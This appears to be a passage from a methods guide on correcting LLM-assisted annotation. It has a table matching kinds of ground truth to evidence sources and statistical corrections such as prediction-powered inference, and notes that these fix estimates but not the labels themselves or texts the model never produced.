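| External fact | Evidence gathered without seeing the model's label | Prediction-powered inference or design-based supervised learning | Errors and gaps in the evidence |
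| Written definition | Trained annotators, with an expert reviewing some of their labels | Codebook revision, then design-based supervised learning, with bounds for ambiguous texts | The expert's unwritten rules |
| Judgements of a named population | People drawn from that population | Models of individuals or of the spread of answers, weighted to match the population | Views of people who didn't take part |

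Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning correct averages and comparisons, but they leave the wrong labels in the dataset. A classifier trained on the 10,000 comments would still learn to label too many comments as toxic. To improve training data, a team has to change the labels, for example by revising the codebook and labelling the texts again.

Neither kind of correction can supply missing texts. If a model wrote the 10,000 comments, the corrected figure of 28% applies to that model's comments, not the website's. The team would need to collect real comments of the kinds the model rarely writes, and check a random sample from the site.
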